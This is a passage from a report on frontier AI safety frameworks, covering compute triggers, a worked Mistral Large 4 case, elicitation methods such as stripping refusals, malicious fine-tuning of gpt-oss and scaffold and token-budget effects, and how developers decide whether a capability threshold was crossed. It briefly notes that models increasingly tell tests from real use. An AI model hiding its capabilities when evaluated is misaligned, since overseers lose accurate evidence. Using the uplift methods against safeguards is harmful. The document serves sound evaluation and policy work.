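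Magic's history shows why a trigger based on growth should count effective compute. Its V3 model, from early 2026, used 3.85 × 10^24 operations, V4 in July used 1.91 × 10^24 and the largest V5 in September used 1.63 × 10^24. A rule based on raw compute would not have required any new evaluations, because the totals were falling. But Magic estimates that V4's methods were 11 times as efficient as V3's, and V5's were 24 times as efficient as V4's. By those figures, effective compute rose about 5.5-fold from V3 to V4 and about 20-fold from V4 to V5, so METR's rule would have required a full evaluation of both. Testing only every six months could have missed V5, which came two months after V4.

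Measuring effective compute takes some judgement that measuring raw compute does not, because someone has to estimate the gain from each new method. A company that wants to avoid an evaluation can underestimate that gain. Magic had an incentive to estimate high, because it was announcing its efficiency as an achievement.

Compute can also overstate danger. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to turn text into speech. It passes the compute test for a general-purpose model but does not count as one because it can do only narrow tasks. A company with an inefficient method could likewise use 10^25 operations to train a mediocre chatbot. The rebuttal procedure can correct these overestimates. But a compute limit alone would miss a very capable model trained with less compute, so a drafter should pair the limit with a benchmark.

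### Running Mistral Large 4 through the template

Mistral's Large 4 is a good test case because the company's chief executive has called extreme risks science fiction, and the company has published enough scores to check the model against a completed template. The limits below are invented, and most are a little lower than the scores METR's template lists for leading models.

| Area | Test | Reference scores in METR's template | Limit in this example |
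| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 85.7% (GPT-4o) | 80% |
| Mathematics | MATH | 76.6% (GPT-4o) | 70% |
| Biological weapons | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 79% (human expert), 57.4% (GPT-4o) | 50% |
| Cyberattacks | Cybench (hacking competitions) | None | 20% |
| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% |

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and announced that it solved 37 of Cybench's 40 challenges (93%). The limit in this example is eight. A single score over a limit is enough to end the template's light rules, so they would stop applying regardless of the other four rows.

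The choice of 20% hardly matters. The best Cybench score that Epoch AI recorded for 2025 was 82%, so a company would have had to start full testing even if it had set its limit at the world's best result from a year earlier. To avoid full testing, it would have needed a limit above 93%, which would be hard to defend to an auditor.

The team would then have notified the chief executive and the auditor, and the company would have started a full evaluation of the preview. METR's rules for repeating the evaluation would have worked less well. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and then published the weights of the improved version. The rules would probably not have required a new evaluation, because six months had not passed and effective compute is unlikely to have quadrupled, although nobody outside Mistral can check. Yet according to Mistral, the model's score on Terminal-Bench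 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The company could have followed the template exactly and still published a noticeably stronger model that nobody had fully evaluated. For open weights, a drafter should require the full evaluation on the exact version that the company will publish.

The EU's trigger is harder to check from outside. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at a time. A common rule of thumb, which Magic also uses, is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token:

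6 × 49 billion × 34 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

Large 4 therefore exceeded the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. Its token count does not appear to be public. DeepSeek V4 Pro has almost the same number of active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which put it just under the threshold.

The hardware gives another rough estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Assuming each chip managed 10^15 useful operations a second, they would have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month. California's threshold is ten times higher and would have taken about ten months. Large 4 may well be over the EU's threshold and is probably under California's.

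If it is over, Mistral would have trouble arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. It has called Large 4 "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and said it ranks in the top five on an independent cyber index. Mistral could point to weaker results in programming. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that outside tests exposed gaps there, though they supported the cyber claims. It is not publicly known whether Mistral has made any such argument to the Commission.

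### What Mistral tested before it published the weights

Mistral did not release the weights with the preview. It set aside the rest of October for red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system or find its faults. The testers were cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, and Mistral promised them the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". That was a good choice, because a version that refuses less shows more accurately what a criminal could do after removing the refusals.

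Mistral released the weights on 29 October, 23 days after the preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the extra training had raised the model's scores in cyber defence as well as coding. The testers were therefore examining a model that Mistral was still changing. Unless Mistral kept updating their copies, they did not test the version that the public received.

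Mistral announced the red-teaming on the same day it said it would release the weights by the end of the month. It may have been willing to miss that date, but it does not appear to have named any finding that would have made it hold the weights back. Without such a condition, the red-teaming could not work as an if-then commitment.

Besides its Cybench results, Mistral has published other results about cyber risk. The preview scored 82% on the test of reproducing and patching vulnerabilities, the highest of any model. The final version scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and fixing flaws. These results measure usefulness to defenders, as Mistral says, but they also measure a skill that attackers need, because reproducing a vulnerability requires making the flaw work.

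Mistral also wrote that the model's capabilities "extend beyond what it was explicitly trained for". In internal tests, the model was useful for analysing malware, deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, and writing rules to detect attacks. These are all defensive tasks, and Mistral may have expected the model to manage them. Still, as with Anthropic's Mythos, the training plan didn't fully show what the model would be able to do, so a screening test should cover dangerous capabilities that the company never trained for, including those in biology.

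No biology or chemistry results for Large 4 appear to be public. This gap is larger than any in the cyber results, because a cyber score does not show whether a model can help with a pathogen. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test that costs little to run, so even a company that thinks biological risk is fiction could publish a score.

The safety figure that Mistral did publish is a refusal rate. The final version refused an average of 96.6% of harmful cyber requests from three public test sets, up from about 95% for the preview. Mistral says this is the highest rate it has measured among open models, with Kimi K3 at 94% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51%. A high refusal rate protects people who use the model through Mistral's own service. It offers much less protection now that, as Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) notes, anyone can download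 the model and run it independently. The refusal rate also cannot replace a screening test, because it measures how often the model refuses harmful requests rather than whether it could carry them out.

Mistral can reasonably defend the release by pointing to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, which scored 57% on the Cyber Index in Mistral's own chart, six points higher than Large 4. A criminal who wanted such a model already had one, and defenders in Europe gained one that they could run on their own machines. That might justify publishing the weights after a full evaluation, but it doesn't justify skipping the evaluation, because DeepSeek's cyber score is not evidence about Large 4's other capabilities.

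Mistral still appears to have published no safety framework and no model report for Large 4, but it may have filed both privately with the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the Code of Practice, which requires companies to send these documents to the Office but to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would at least show whether Large 4 counts as one.

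Some of the most thorough outside testing may come after the release. LeMagIT reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense intends to test the model in depth. Mistral could use any alarming findings only to fix the next version.

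## Testing hard enough that a low score means something

A company can start full testing on time and still miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model solves 5% of the tasks in a hacking test. It may be bad at hacking, or the testers may have given it muddled instructions, poor tools or too little time. Testers can find out which only by giving the model clearer instructions, better tools and more time, and seeing whether its score rises.

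Leaders who expect a low score have little reason to pay for thorough testing. The invented test from earlier catches 90% of dangerous models if the testers work hard and 50% if they don't. For a leader who starts at a 2% chance of danger, a negative result lowers the estimate to about 1.1% after the half-hearted test and 0.2% after the thorough one. The extra work seems to lower it by less than one percentage point. For a leader who starts at 50%, the estimates are 36% and 10%, so the extra work looks well worth the money. Both leaders are reasoning correctly, but the sceptic will probably stop early. A drafter should therefore fix the amount of effort before anyone sees a score.

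### When testers may stop

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says elicitation should aim to show what a motivated bad actor could get a model to do. It adds that elicitation has no clear endpoint, because testers can always find some way to raise a score. A sceptic could fairly object that the work would never end.

METR's example guidelines (2024) propose a practical limit. Testers first practise on one set of tasks and sort the failures. Some are "spurious", meaning easy to fix and unrelated to ability, as when the model refuses or a bug cuts off its instructions. Others are "real", as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Fixes for a third group help on some tasks and hurt on others. Testers fix every spurious failure and work on the rest until they have dealt with all the major types, or with the top five if new types keep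 appearing. They then run a separate set of tasks. If a spurious failure occurs there, they fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.

This procedure suits a developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities, because testers have to explain each failure before they can count it as evidence that the model lacks a capability. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

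In December 2025, METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve published safety frameworks. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no such commitment. Microsoft's commitment is one of the better ones, because it requires testers to match the resources of the attackers they are worried about. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% on this point, but wanted Microsoft to state what resources it assumes attackers have.

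### Prompts, tools and agent software

By 2023 there was good evidence that cheap changes could greatly improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collected published results and converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of five if it improves a model's performance as much as training with five times the compute would. Most of the techniques studied had a gain above five, and some exceeded 20.

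| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model choose among 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

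METR's template requires a new evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so any of these techniques could matter as much as a new model. But the gains often apply to only one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own and had low confidence in each individual figure.

Agent software, also known as a scaffold, lets a model issue commands, see the results and continue. Bad software can hide nearly all of a model's ability. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported that models had success rates of 5% and 24% on two types of software attack, and Google's Project Zero reached 100% and 76% by changing the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, published success rates with GPT-4o had reached about 40%, and another team got the same model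 to 92% in five weeks.

More recent comparisons have had mixed results on how much the choice of agent software matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five current models with three kinds of agent software on the same questions. Changing the software moved the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus, by as much as 28 percentage points. However, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding agents against its own default software, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found no advantage. The largest gains probably come from replacing a bad setup, and elaborate software may add little to a decent one. Testers should try several setups and report the best score.

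### More tries and larger budgets

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has about a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. Whether a criminal gets 30 attempts depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks the attacker can restart, such as analysing a program on a private computer, from attacks that leave traces, such as guessing passwords on a site that locks the account. A best-of-30 score is fair for the first kind but overstates the risk for the second, so testers should publish single-attempt results too.

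Models also do better with longer attempts, and newer models gain more from them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models far more tokens than usual, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10. Older models usually stopped making progress early, so low token limits were reasonable when those models were the best available.

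AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models can complete, 80% of the time, hacking tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to 14 hours. A company that keeps testing with last year's token budget could see fairly flat scores while its models become much better hackers, and a sceptical leader would take those scores as confirmation that the models lack dangerous capabilities.

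AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% in simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial plant. Using the larger budget required no particular technical skill from the operator.

The effect of a larger inference budget varies a lot by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones and repeated chances to submit an answer. The larger budgets added about 12 points on average in research mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of the two software engineering benchmarks.

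Feedback explains some of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. A hacker can usually see right away whether an attempt worked, but someone growing a virus may wait days to find out, so a large token budget should help less there.

McFadyen and colleagues also offer a way to decide when a budget is big enough. They compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

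growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ 0.301

They call growth weak when the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, growth is about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the testers should continue. A framework can include this rule, which sets the same stopping point whether or not the people applying it expect dangerous capabilities. But the rule needs many runs. AISI's set has 71 hacking tasks with five runs of each, so a single extra success adds 0.28 points to the score, and one or two lucky runs can decide whether the curve looks flat. A flat curve also applies only to the setup that produced it, since different tools might make scores rise again.

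A model may use less than the resource limit a company reports. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a post on LessWrong, found that agents with larger resource budgets used more in total but a smaller share of their budget. Testers should therefore report actual use and check whether the model stopped early.

### Removing refusals and training further

Refusals can distort a full evaluation as badly as they distort a screening test. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a test that asks for long answers about making biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, the model beat the experts. Testers therefore need a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. They need it even if the company will keep the model on its own servers, because users may find a jailbreak.

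Further training can also add skill. In an early measurement, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's successive rounds of training on the finished GPT-4 had raised its score on a set of agent tasks by 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts and tools added less. The developer is therefore in a better position than most outsiders to find out what its model can do, which makes it harder for outsiders to compensate if the developer tests half-heartedly.

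Wei and colleagues showed that a model may need little training to get better at hacking. They ran an open model with 32 billion parameters on 54 hacking puzzles written for high school students, then trained it on its 33 successful runs, without help from a human expert or a stronger model. The training improved its performance on 36 puzzles it had not seen. Longer training made its answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated tries.

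They then compared this with other methods under a limit of eight hours' use of one advanced chip, at a cost of less than $36. The best method had the model read its failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. The methods within this budget raised the success rate from 58% to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Part of that gain comes from counting several tries instead of one, and the puzzles were easy. Still, these methods cost so little that a company that leaves them out of its hacking tests has not tested very hard.

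### Expert time

Staff time is probably the larger expense. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out its procedure within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures takes a lot of labour.

Spending more hours on an agent does not guarantee a better result. In March 2025, Palisade Research ran a hacking competition for AI agents with $7,500 in prizes. It had chosen the 20 challenges so that its own agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, while four others each solved 19. One of the four had taken about 500 hours to develop and another only 17. Bringing in someone with a fresh approach may therefore help more than giving the same team another month.

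Palisade's second competition shows how an experienced team can get a misleadingly low score. One of its agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first event but solved 5 of 62 in the second, where the best outside agent solved 20. About two-thirds of the new challenges required contact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. A leader who already expected the agent to fail could have taken its score as proof that it was weak.

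### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

A developer that publishes weights should test the model a criminal could make from the release. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods in three steps:

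1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions. Early tests showed that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into real procedures for it to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, with a command line and a browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

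OpenAI compared the modified model mainly with o3, which it had already judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, the modified model scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. In hacking, the training made little difference. Without hints, neither model solved any of the simulated network attacks. Extra methods, such as choosing the best of several next steps, added no more than four points. OpenAI estimated that the modified model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

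Other developers of open models should copy this approach, because a low score after a serious attempt to raise it is much better evidence than a low score on the released version. A sceptic would also welcome the result, but the test had gaps. Wallace and colleagues used simple agent software and fairly small sets of training data, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In the hacking tests, the model often stopped too soon and guessed, or mishandled its tools. Some failures of this kind count as spurious under METR's guidelines, so better agent software might have raised the score.

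METR (2025) reviewed the methods beforehand and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. One recommendation led to the correction of an early version of a biology test that had been overestimating the models. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High, which limits what outsiders can conclude from any result.

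A small company may not be able to spend millions on attacking its own model. It could start by removing refusals and adding the browser, which are the cheapest parts and produced most of the improvement in biology.

### GPT-5 in another company's software

OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5, a closed model released in the same month, that the model was about as good at hacking as o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, challenged that assessment after putting GPT-5 into its own platform. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On real websites, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

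XBOW produced these figures itself, and it profits if customers believe that its platform brings out hidden abilities. The figures also don't show how much the platform added, because the 55% came from a mixture of Anthropic and Google models running in the same platform. To measure the platform's effect, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 with and without it on the same tasks. XBOW also didn't publish a score for o3, though de Moor and Ziegler remark that they had little success with that model.

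The case is still good evidence that a developer's tests can miss an improvement, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI missed a threshold. With the software held constant, GPT-5 was clearly better than the best models XBOW had used before, an advance that OpenAI's comparison with o3 had not picked up. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds. But XBOW did not dispute OpenAI's judgment that GPT-5 was below High for cyber risk, and Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, found it smarter than earlier models but not a dependable offensive tool. OpenAI first applied safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model seven months later, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

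### Judging the effort from a safety report

A reader can check most of this from the published report alone. The last column of the table applies the checks to gpt-oss.

| What to look for | Adequate effort | OpenAI's gpt-oss test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | The exact version for release, and a helpful-only copy | A near-final version, with refusals close to zero |
| Budget | Tokens, time and cost per attempt, and a curve that has flattened | Curves for some tests, flat in biology |
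| Tries | Single-try score, best score over many tries, and the number of tries | Twelve tries in hacking, with an estimate for hundreds |
| Tools and training | Whatever a capable attacker could add | Browser, command line and further training, but simple agent software |
| Failed runs | Reasons for the failures, with easy faults fixed | Common faults listed for hacking, some perhaps fixable |
| Stronger tester | Another skilled team tries to beat the score | METR reviewed the methods, and SecureBio helped with extra biology tests |

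Test results can differ greatly between versions of a model. Epoch AI found that people disagreed about Anthropic's Mythos Preview partly because it had two versions, the later one much stronger. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). No item in the table fully deals with this problem.

When a developer's leaders expect no dangerous capabilities, the comparison with a stronger tester deserves the most weight, because a team can remove the refusals, spend the tokens and fill in every other row without much curiosity about the result. In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests that another team then try to improve it. For hacking, a company could offer a prize to anyone who beats its published score by a set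 margin on harmless challenges. Palisade's prizes totaled $7,500, and a leader who is confident in the low score should expect to pay out nothing. Biology needs vetted testers instead, because a public contest in making pathogens would itself be dangerous.

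## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Rigorous testing does not always settle whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 but still did not know whether the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. What a company should do in that position depends on whether it has to prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

### The burden of proof

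Under a proof-of-danger rule, safeguards apply only once evidence shows that the model has the dangerous capability. Meta's 2025 framework came close to this with its "uniquely enable" test. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Meta would block the release of a model that provided significant uplift, but would stop development only if the model would uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario.

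Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. Anthropic's policy worked this way in May 2025. It required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be far enough below it.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a model is dangerous. A proof-of-danger rule set at 90% confidence would not require safeguards, but a rule-out standard that allows a remaining risk of 5% would. The two give the same result below 5% and above 90%, so the burden of proof matters only in between. In biology, many recent models probably fall in that range, because the quick tests no longer settle whether they are dangerous.

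Under a proof-of-danger rule, a leader who doubts the danger can delay safeguards almost indefinitely by asking for another study, which always sounds reasonable. By the time the study is finished, the company may have a newer model that nobody has studied. Under a rule-out standard, the safeguards stay on while the studies run, so the leader has a reason to fund tests, though still not very demanding ones.

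Drafters can easily miss that leaders can rule out a capability without any evidence if the framework requires only that they consider it absent. If the rule-out standard is a probability of danger below 5%, a leader who thinks that 2% of such models are dangerous meets it before anyone has run a test.

To prevent this, a framework can require decision-makers to start from a 50% probability that the model is dangerous, whatever they privately believe. The evidence then has to lower that probability to 5%. With the invented test used earlier, a safe model is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to get a clean result. One clean result therefore lowers the probability only to 10%, so the company needs a second one from an independent test, which lowers it to about 1.2%.

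If the doubters are right, a rule-out standard places an unnecessary burden on developers. A safe model would pass both tests only 81% of the time, so nearly one safe model in five would carry unneeded safeguards until the company tested further. For some capabilities, no affordable test can show that a model lacks them, so the standard amounts to permanent safeguards on every fairly capable model. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is a cheap classifier. It is much harder to accept for a company that publishes open weights, although a wrong answer also does the most damage there because nobody can reverse the release. A framework could use a rule-out standard for safeguards that impose little burden and require more evidence of danger before imposing more burdensome ones.

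### The crossings that developers have declared

Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but applied them anyway. It explained that it could not rule out the need because the model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. It added that it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

The table lists this decision alongside some later ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the two levels Anthropic now has for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

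| Date | Model | Danger | Decision | Evidence | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | Clearly better scores than the previous model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High, as a precaution | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
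| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | Alert threshold reached | Useful technical knowledge in some scenarios | Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattacks | Treated as High, as a precaution | No definitive evidence that it could automate whole attacks | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1, but not CB-2 | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, and no better on several of its disqualifying weaknesses | Anthropic |
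| November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | New biological weapons | Not CB-2 | Strong help with analysis, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Anthropic |

Developers applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the models were dangerous. A proof-of-danger rule would have allowed them to release all three without those safeguards. These cases are the best practical argument for a rule-out standard, but they don't show that the safeguards were necessary, since any of the three models may have been harmless.

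In every row of the table, the developer decided whether its own model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, one team tests the model and writes a report, another team criticises the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide. This lets the critics present their objections, but at a developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities, they have to persuade a chief executive who doubts the danger. A drafter could let either official declare that a threshold has been reached, but require both officials and the internal critics to sign before the company concludes that it has not.

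Unclear results have not always led to safeguards at Anthropic either. In November 2025 the company concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached CBRN-4, its next threshold for weapons of this kind, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked. That threshold concerned helping a second-tier state weapons programme to perform like a first-tier one, and Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who such actors are and what they lack. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic again ruled out CB-2 with some uncertainty.

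In May 2025, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold was enough for Anthropic to turn on the safeguards. By 2026, the company was tolerating growing doubt about higher thresholds. The models may really have been below them, and the policy had also changed. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the tests on Mythos Preview, notes that since February 2026 Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Cost may also have played a part, because the higher thresholds were the expensive ones under the old policy. If the burden of proof can shift at Anthropic, which takes these dangers seriously, a drafter should expect it to shift sooner at a company that does not.

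The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected dangerous capabilities, and their companies also had the strongest models. The table therefore cannot show whether these companies declared crossings because their leaders believed in the danger or because their models had crossed more thresholds. A company with weaker models would have had fewer crossings to report, however worried its leaders were.

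### Similar models from different makers

To separate the effect of leaders' beliefs from that of a model's capability, a researcher would want to compare two models that score similarly on the same outside test, where only one developer declared that a threshold had been reached. Good matches are hard to find, and in the closest ones, the developers' different decisions could have other explanations.

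OpenAI and xAI can be roughly compared on biology. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability. xAI released Grok 4 the same month, and its model card reported biology scores well above those of human experts. xAI declared no capability threshold reached because its framework had none for biology. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's limit was that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, which measures refusals rather than ability. Disbelief in dangerous capabilities is unlikely to explain the difference, since Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was predicting AI more intelligent than any human.

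Two developers who both expect danger can also respond differently to similar scores. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had a much quieter launch, was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two models almost exactly tied in the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, according to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* OpenAI had treated general-purpose models as High for cyber risk since GPT-5.4. Anthropic's policy still had no cyber threshold in February 2026, so its more dramatic response may not have been triggered by a formal commitment.

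Some Chinese developers of open models have declared no thresholds crossed, but this may not make them a better test, because a company without a safety framework has no threshold to cross. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai in 2025.

Lack of capability explains some of this silence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it performed worse than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on cyber tasks. OpenAI had judged GPT-5 to be below its High threshold for cyber capability. If Moonshot had used that threshold, it would probably have had nothing to declare.

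Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was stronger, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models. TechInformed reports that it never got as far as running its own code in 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a network, but the network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

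DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes the AI Security Institute's comparison of open and closed models on 70 cyber tests. DeepSeek's model ranked between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison with GPT-5 suggests that DeepSeek's model may also have been below OpenAI's threshold. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these companies, but the institute produced the rankings.

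GLM-5.2 is the model most likely to have crossed a threshold without anyone declaring it. In the institute's tests, its closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That same month, OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability for cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the Cybench challenges given 30 tries at each, and Anthropic reported signs of cyber abilities that it had expected to appear later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits and that it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

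This is only suggestive, because Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex are different models, and models with similar total scores can have different skills. We also can't tell from the tests what Z.ai's leaders believe. They may expect dangerous capabilities but see no reason to publish a threshold.

The delay between closed and open models gives another rough check. The Decoder reports an estimate from the British institute that open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If GPT-5.3-Codex had reached OpenAI's High level by February 2026, open models should have reached it between about June and September. Mistral released Large 4 in October and has not declared any threshold reached. But the estimate is for the best open models, and OpenAI treated its model as High only because it could not be sure the model fell below that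 level.

A framework can use this kind of comparison without settling what anyone believes. It could require a developer to act if an outside body finds that its model matches one for which another company has declared a threshold reached. The developer would have to either declare that its own model has reached the threshold or publish evidence that the model is less dangerous. A sceptic might reasonably object to being bound by a rival's caution, particularly after dismissing it as marketing, but the option to publish evidence answers much of this objection. The rule would also need a fixed list of tests, so that the developer could not choose the one on which its model looks weakest.

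### Anthropic's staff surveys

When test results are no longer clear, companies rely on judgement. Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research, AI R&D-4, at a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. By late 2025 its models were becoming too capable for the tests designed to rule this out. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 three months later. Only a score below 0.6 would have clearly ruled the capability out. Opus 4.6, using experimental agent software, also made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

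Anthropic therefore asked its own staff, in two surveys that differed in several ways.

| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the heaviest users of Claude Code | 16, including people from general research and maintenance roles |
| Result that would rule the threshold out | Under half say the model can replace a junior researcher, and the median productivity boost is below threefold | None set beforehand |
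| First answers | Nobody thought the model had crossed the threshold | 11 thought replacement unlikely within three months, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already possible |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Median estimate of productivity gain | 100% | 100% |

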